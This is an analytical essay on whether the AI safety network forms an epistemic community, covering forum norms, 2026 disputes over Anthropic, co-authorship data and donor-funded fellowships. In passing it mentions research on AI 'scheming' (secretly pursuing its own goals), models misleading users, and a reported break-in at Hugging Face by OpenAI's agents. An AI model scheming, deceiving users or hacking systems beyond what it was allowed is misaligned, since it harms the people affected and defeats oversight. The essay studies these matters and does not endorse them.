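Forums have their own standards. To join the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, even professional alignment researchers must earn existing members' trust, for instance by posting good work on LessWrong. Outsiders often reject these standards. Krueger wrote that some unsupported claims on LessWrong make established researchers think its users are overconfident and ignorant. Researchers in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability rediscover existing methods.

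A group of researchers quoted in Transformer criticised work on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. They compared this work to research on ape language about fifty years ago, when scientists who hoped to find language in apes read too much into the animals' behaviour. The group takes the risk of scheming seriously but wants stricter evidence for it. The network thus shares habits, such as expressing beliefs as probabilities, but people can gain acceptance in at least two ways, through the forums and through conferences, and success in one may not bring acceptance in the other.

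### The 2026 splits over a common policy enterprise

On 9 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns*). Public attention to AI risk rose quickly, and the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026, *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*). Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon and was about to join METR, which evaluates AI models independently. In November 2025 Carlsmith had left the network's largest funder and joined Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude.

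On 8 October Bengio asked researchers who put safety first to leave the leading companies. He acknowledged "real reasons to continue", above all access to information and resources that the public lacks. But he thinks safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough.

The quarrel then turned to Anthropic. On 18 November, the day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety (2026) publicised *The MisAnthropic Statement* in an announcement titled *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*. The statement's signatories accuse Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and of using a reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. In *'Not a safe AI company'*, Constantin (2026) sets out the Center's charges, including that in February Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally. More than 1,000 people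 had signed the statement by 24 November, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

The signatories include Hendrycks, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations. They also include Guillaume Verdon, who wants faster AI development; Rumman Chowdhury, who works on AI ethics; and Émile Torres, a prominent critic of longtermism. Hendrycks said that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything".

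People can reach the same verdict on Anthropic for opposite reasons. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf faults the company for having worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about the harm its chatbots could do now. Criticism from inside the network began before the statement. The Effective Altruism Forum page *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarises one author's claim that Anthropic's governance was weak, opaque and open to influence from investors.

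These disagreements could still be about tactics within one enterprise. Haas allowed for internal debate, and the ozone case included industry scientists who kept their beliefs. Nearly everyone in the AI dispute says development should be slower and more closely supervised.

But this disagreement is deeper than most disagreements about tactics, because some members help build the technology that others want to stop. In the survey of 17 experts, Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, said that if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might think something was going wrong. The evidence for a single community is weakest on this criterion.

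### What 6,442 papers show about separate communities

Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separately AI safety and AI ethics researchers work. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Of these papers, 2,874 had only safety keywords, 2,959 had only ethics keywords, and 609 had both.

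Roytburg and Miller then drew a network linking people who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the set. Among the remaining 4,564 authors, 83.1 percent of collaborations were within one camp. They describe these as ties between people who work exclusively on safety or on ethics. By their own count, however, 51 percent of these authors had a mixed record, so many do not belong neatly to either camp.

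The paper shuffles the safety and ethics labels among the authors and measures again to see what chance would produce. Some of its results differ from chance much less than its wording suggests.

| Measure | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes between the camps that pass through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| The same, for the best-connected 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% |
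| The 1% measure after removing 100 leading authors | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Safety–ethics pairs within five steps of each other | 16.9% | 21.5% |

Roytburg and Miller conclude that a few people hold the two fields together and that the connection is fragile. But the shuffled network depends on a few people almost as heavily as the real one, and its top 1 percent measure also falls to zero. Most of this dependence would appear in any field where some authors write far more papers than others. The last row is better evidence of separation, since fewer safety and ethics researchers are within easy reach of one another than expected by chance.

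Separate clusters of co-authors show who works with whom. People write papers together because they share a laboratory, a method or a supervisor, so two specialities within chemistry might form similar clusters without either having a policy aim. A citation network would show who draws on whose work, but people also cite papers to attack them. Neither kind of network shows whether people share values, causal beliefs or a policy enterprise. Roytburg and Miller say they measured social and institutional separation, which is compatible with an exchange of ideas. Their data also cannot show whether the safety camp is one community or several, because they gave everyone in it the same label.

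Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the topics of AI ethics and AI safety papers. They found that ethics papers deal more with injustice and tangible harm, while safety papers deal more with anticipating what capable systems might do. Transparency, reproducibility and inadequate governance are concerns in both.

### Rival communities and the definition of AI

Hendrik Schopmans, whose short definition Ahmed and her co-authors borrowed, has since described the experts around AI differently. In *The global governance of … what exactly?* (2026), he argues that several epistemic communities have competed to define what AI is, what problems it causes and how to govern it. In his view, experts ranging from computer scientists to civil society groups turned "AI" into something governments could govern, rather than helping governments solve a ready-made problem, and the result could have been different.

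Roytburg and Miller argue that major international reports on AI safety concentrate on technical control and existential risk and largely neglect bias, while UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics cover fairness and leave out long-term catastrophe. Officials will see different problems depending on which of these documents they start from.

Schopmans's account fits Cross's finding that experts do best when they shape the initial terms of a debate. On this account, the AI safety network needs only to offer one coherent definition of the problem to count as an epistemic community, not to speak for AI expertise as a whole. Its members share a diagnosis that comes close to such a definition, but they do not share remedies.

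### Interest group, social movement or overlapping communities

Haas's interest groups have no shared causal beliefs. Opponents of AI regulation use the label more crudely, claiming that money explains the warnings. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, concedes that many well-funded groups promote concern about AI and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism, but argues that industry insiders and political groups are amplifying the backlash for their own reasons. Johnston signed the statement against Anthropic and runs a campaigning organisation, so he is a party to the dispute. His concession still matters, but funding alone does not make a network an interest group, since scientists need money too. Economic self-interest also poorly explains why some people resign from AI companies over safety.

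"Social movement" describes part of the network well. In March 2026 between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people protested outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Soares spoke there, although his organisation, MIRI, had spent decades treating public persuasion as a distraction. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First, who in effect wants a movement, told Transformer that the community's concerns will be left out of legislation unless it joins with organised constituencies. The commentator Anton Leicht disagrees, and in effect wants to preserve something closer to an epistemic community. He thinks the community's best assets are expert credibility and vague public support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could ruin both.

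On the evidence, the network is best described as "several overlapping communities". Some technical researchers and policy specialists come close to Haas's definition because they share a diagnosis, have recognised expertise and advise governments. Campaigners share their alarm but need not have their expertise. Safety staff at AI companies share the diagnosis but pursue a different remedy. The coalition against Anthropic is wider still and resembles a movement united by an opponent. Ahmed's description of one coherent community may have fitted the period she studied, around 2022 and 2023, better than it fits 2026.

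Haas's test is whether members withdraw from the debate when evidence undermines their causal beliefs. It would help to distinguish these groups, but the network has not yet faced a clear case of such evidence. Events in 2026 mostly supported those beliefs, as when hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Members do revise smaller beliefs. Forecasters have changed their predicted dates, and Google DeepMind has pulled back from some of its work on mechanistic interpretability.

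Bengio's change of mind is the most striking reversal, but he moved towards alarm. He says he had believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. Someone whose career depends on preventing a catastrophe could feel the same pressure in the opposite direction. If powerful AI has not arrived by the end of 2027, the forecasters will have been wrong about timing, but a member could admit this and still believe that such AI would be dangerous.

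## How journalists describe the network and how its members reply

Journalists have written a great deal about the AI safety network, but very few call it an epistemic community. The clearest use of the term is in Tech Policy Press, a website about technology and democracy, where Frazier, a law professor, quoted a paper by Ahmed and her co-authors on "this epistemic community's members" in May 2024. He did not define the term, and his idea of membership is much looser than Haas's. He thought shared concerns were enough to make someone a member, and compared the community to play-doh that takes the shape of whoever held it last. Victor Zhenyi Wang cited the same paper in Tech Policy Press that September, but for the "epistemic culture" of AI safety.

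Other journalists describe a network of this kind without using the academic term "epistemic community". They report mostly on money and jobs, so their work is most useful on institutionalisation, the step in which experts take posts inside government. They say much less about what members accept as proof.

### Recruitment on campus

In July 2023, nine months before Ahmed's paper appeared, the Washington Post published Nitasha Tiku's investigation of student recruitment. The Anchorage Daily News reprinted it as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). Tiku interviewed Ahmed, who attributed the movement's influence on AI culture to the social settings where its members exchange ideas.

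Tiku reported that Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on preparing people to work against rogue AI. That October, Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* reported that the funder had spent more than $330 million to address harms from future AI models, so the two outlets probably counted different grants. AI safety groups had appeared on about 20 campuses in a year and a half. An undergraduate who led one could receive up to $80,000 a year, plus $14,500 for health insurance and up to $100,000 for the group's expenses.

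One of these leaders, Gabriel Mukobi, had announced the Stanford AI Alignment group with a drawing of a tree, in which promising students rose from the roots through a "pipeline". He wrote that the group would "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors", because some people considered the field disreputable. His email inviting students to a seminar did not mention effective altruism or longtermism. This is good evidence that one group avoided experts likely to disagree with it, though a student club's recruitment plan is weak evidence of how senior researchers behave.

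Paul Edwards, who taught a Stanford class on human extinction, told Tiku that the forums worked like peer review, since authors revised their posts in response to comments, but he thought they bypassed academia. By the time of the article, Stanford's computer science department was planning a regular class on alignment.

Timnit Gebru, who once co-led Google's Ethical AI team, told Tiku that the conversation about AI had been "hijacked". She had criticised effective altruism's influence on AI safety in a 2022 opinion essay for WIRED. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that harms such as algorithmic racism deserve a robust response and have the same root as the larger risks, because both arise when AI systems do not behave as their programmers intended. He said the larger risks had lacked attention partly because people saw them as speculative. That explains why a funder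 might choose those risks, but it does not show whether the funder's money later drew attention away from other harms. The claim of a common root is also doubtful, because a lender's algorithm can discriminate while doing exactly what its programmers wanted.

Members of the network took the article fairly calmly. Mukobi said he understood why some people found the movement cultish. An Open Philanthropy employee wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the organisation appreciated the chance to respond to Tiku before publication and was excited by the student groups it had funded. Campus recruitment has continued, sometimes more modestly. 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026) describes the first general meeting of a revived effective altruism club at the University of Pennsylvania, where the pizza was cheap and the president struggled with his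 slides.

### Fellows in Congress

In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon of Politico began a series on the network's influence in Washington. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the first findings for Fortune, wrote that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Many came through a non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that Politico said Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" the institute.

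Politico suggested that the fellows might favour large AI companies with ties to Open Philanthropy, or steer Congress towards distant risks and away from present ones. Levine replied that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and spare smaller ones. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian disagreed, saying that any limit on who may work on "risky" AI would give today's leading companies an advantage. These are predictions about how a law would work, and funding records cannot show which is right.

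The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported in November 2025 that Horizon had started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy. In 2023 it received $11.8 million from Good Ventures, another foundation run by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife. Horizon had placed fellows in the White House and the Defense and Commerce departments, as well as nine in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. The nearly even split in Congress makes it hard to call the programme partisan.

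The Examiner's best evidence of influence concerns export controls on advanced chips, which many effective altruists support. Two fellows worked on these controls, one at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and one at the Bureau of Industry and Security, and both received offers to stay in government. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying advanced chips. His office did not reply when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape it. National security hawks also favour export controls, so Banks might have introduced the bill without a fellow.

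Horizon said that it takes no policy positions, that its fellows and donors span the ideological spectrum, and that host offices decide what fellows work on. Some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, still saw a conflict of interest in letting fellows work on policies that matter to their funder. His objection doesn't depend on what fellows believe, so Horizon cannot fully answer it by showing that their views are diverse.

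On the Effective Altruism Forum, some readers accused Politico of bad faith. They said members had written at length about the basis, likelihood and certainty of their claims about AI risk, and that a professional journalist could easily have found this work. Another member replied that those posts were written for insiders, using jargon that general readers don't know and assumptions they don't share. The same member complained that a movement devoted to evidence had produced arguments about AI catastrophe but little evidence, and measured the results of its AI grants less strictly than those of its charities.

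A different commenter thought it reasonable to raise concerns about conflicts of interest. Open Philanthropy had investments and board seats connected with AI companies, and its co-chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to a co-founder of Anthropic. But the commenter guessed, with 70 percent confidence, that Horizon would not look unusually risky compared with other foundations and companies that court Congress. That comparison would be a fair test of whether Horizon deserves special suspicion, but it would not show that the practice is acceptable.

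### Fellows in newsrooms

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays early-career reporters to work for several months at news organisations such as Bloomberg, Time and The Verge. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, from November 2025, traced Tarbell's money to four funders with strong ties to effective altruism, including the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, Tarbell's largest donor. The programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025.

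The Examiner reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics. But the list also includes deepfakes, bigotry in AI models and the energy use of data centres, which are mostly the concerns of the AI ethics community. Only a few of the topics, such as models that mislead users to pursue their own ends, are distinctive of people who fear an AI catastrophe. The review did not compare the fellows with other AI reporters at the same outlets, so it cannot show that the donors' money changed the coverage.

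The clearest problem arose at NBC News, where a Tarbell fellow reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against non-profits that criticised it, including the Future of Life Institute, which helps fund Tarbell. Tani reported that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter, and that NBC then quietly added a disclosure. Tarbell does disclose its donors, and the Examiner took some of its figures from Tarbell itself, but readers of the original NBC story would have had to look the donors up.

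Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's director, said that a strict firewall separates its funding from its fellows' work, and that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of answering its findings. He was right that who paid the reporter has no bearing on whether the legal threats happened. But funders can affect which stories get written and who writes them without asking for changes to an article. In *Some personal thoughts about working at Tarbell*, a post about job openings, sawyer (2025) described a community of journalists who would hold AI companies accountable and "shape how the world understands transformative AI". That is a more ambitious aim than training reporters, though Tarbell says it does not select fellows for their ideology.

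Tani thought that fellows had produced legitimate scoops, including some critical of Anthropic, but that editors should hesitate to accept journalists paid by an organisation with a point of view. Semafor, his own employer, had briefly hosted a fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work. He also asked a media ethics expert for comment, but the expert declined because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

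### Political attacks and reporting in 2026

In September 2026, after prominent figures in AI called for slower development, Trump administration officials began to attack effective altruism by name. Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that the Defense Department had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that organisations linked to the movement belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex". The left also criticised the movement. Futrelle (2026) argued in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, an article in The Nation, that the movement's excesses went far beyond the alarm about AI that bothered Trump.

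Defenders reply that concern about AI extends far beyond effective altruism. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. A critic could answer that the network's funding and publicity helped to spread this concern. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who admires the movement, came close to agreeing when he said at an effective altruism conference that without these "pioneers" nobody would take the issue very seriously today (*Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, eNCA, 2026). The poll is better evidence that the public now shares the worry than that the worry arose independently of the network.

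Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, told the same reporter that the movement's ideas are strange enough that people can misinterpret them in good faith, and that members could explain them better. He also said it would be false to equate effective altruism with AI safety, since global health and development have received much more of the movement's money for years. This usefully corrects articles that treat the two as one, but it doesn't show that the movement has little influence on AI.

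Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Redwood Research, which investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's new name, and that the next wave of such funding depended on two AI companies listing their shares. If so, some groups that scrutinise AI companies will have more money when those companies prosper. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, made a similar complaint from the perspective of people who want to stop the AI race.

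Critics fault the network both for serving AI companies and for trying to hold them back. Each criticism could be true of different members, or both could be true of one funder that gives money to the companies' critics and hopes to influence the companies from within. In 2023, one forum commenter repeated a campaigner's claim that many effective altruist institutions would not fund public calls for a pause because they could lose their influence inside AI companies. The commenter called this unhealthy.

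### "Epistemic community", "cult", "doomers" and "astroturf"

Critics and scholars use several names for much the same people, but the names make different claims.

| Term | What it asserts | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic community | Recognised experts share values, causal beliefs, standards of proof and a policy aim | Members' writings and testimony, and officials who treat them as experts |
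| Cult | A group controls its members and makes it costly to doubt or leave | Former members' accounts of coercion, isolation or punishment |
| Doomers | People expect AI to cause a catastrophe, usually with the implication that they exaggerate | Their stated probabilities, and reasons to think these are too high |
| Astroturf | A sponsor secretly organises what looks like a spontaneous public movement | Records of hidden payment and direction |

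The New York Post called effective altruism "cult-like" in a story saying the movement had "embedded" more than 80 journalists in newsrooms. A supporter replied in *The New York Post Releases the Most Idiotic Hitpiece* that the story never backs up the word "cult", and asked why the number of journalists should matter, since newsrooms also employ vegetarians and Mormons. The comparison works for reporters who merely hold effective altruist beliefs, but less well for those whose salaries come from donors with an interest in their subject.

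Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, argues at greater length that the movement is "a dangerous cult", beginning with Sam Bankman-Fried and his early mentor, the philosopher William MacAskill. Their relationship is relevant to the movement's judgement and its leading thinkers' influence, but a mentor can give bad advice without controlling anyone. Sjir Hoeijmakers of the charity platform Giving What We Can told eNCA that the movement has no leader, which he considers a good thing, but a leaderless group can still press its members to conform. Naomi Saphra, who studies how AI models work, told Transformer that academics had long viewed the field with the suspicion they would feel towards someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Her comment is evidence of how the field's recruiting looked to outsiders and does not cover what happened to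 people who joined.

Critics with little else in common often use the word "doomers." Sacks uses it when arguing against regulation. On Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a podcast concerned with AI's present harms, a speaker used it in May 2026 to lament that a public figure had been won over. The word also groups someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent with someone who puts it at 95 percent. If it covers everyone who sees at least a moderate risk, it applies to most Americans and no longer identifies a network.

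An investigation in the Stanford Review, a student newspaper, comes closest to a charge of astroturfing. Justin Wang (2026), in *INVESTIGATION*, alleged a premeditated effort to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown through political action committees, philanthropies, research groups and advocates. In September, Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, had questioned whether groups that warn about AI are independent of Anthropic. Astroturfing requires concealment as well as planning, since every serious campaign plans and Haas expected experts with a common policy enterprise to work together. The forum posts Ahmed saw, in which people suggested playing down their ties to effective altruism, are relevant to concealment, but they don't show that anyone paid members of the public to pretend to be worried.

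Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* describes the industry's own campaign, which includes non-profits, advertising and $100 million super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, back one network of such groups, Leading the Future. It openly calls itself a national political operation, so it is not astroturf either, however much it spends.

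### Whether the academic term is neutral

Calling a group an "epistemic community" in Haas's sense raises its standing, because the term implies that its members have recognised expertise. Ahmed's shorter definition does not require expertise, and her article explains members' beliefs by their forums, funders and careers. Readers can easily take such an explanation as a reason to doubt the beliefs, even though the same method would also explain the beliefs of climate scientists or the AI ethics community. Frazier's article shows that this isn't inevitable. He quoted Ahmed to argue that the community would last, and thought its range of countries and professions made it harder to dismiss.

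Hostile writers can use the same description with very few changes. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), published by the Foundation for Freedom Online, an advocacy group that campaigns against online censorship, describes "ostensibly neutral experts" who use ties to government, industry and the media to become overseers of new technology. The experts, their access and their move into institutions all fit Haas's concept. The word "ostensibly" adds an accusation of bad faith, which needs separate evidence. The group cites some experts' earlier work against disinformation and the METR chief executive's support for open borders. These facts may indicate the experts' politics, but they do not show that the experts are insincere about AI or wrong about its dangers.

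A writer can use the academic term neutrally by applying it to both sides of a dispute. Calling people who fear catastrophe an epistemic community and their critics "researchers" implies that only the first group's beliefs have a social history.
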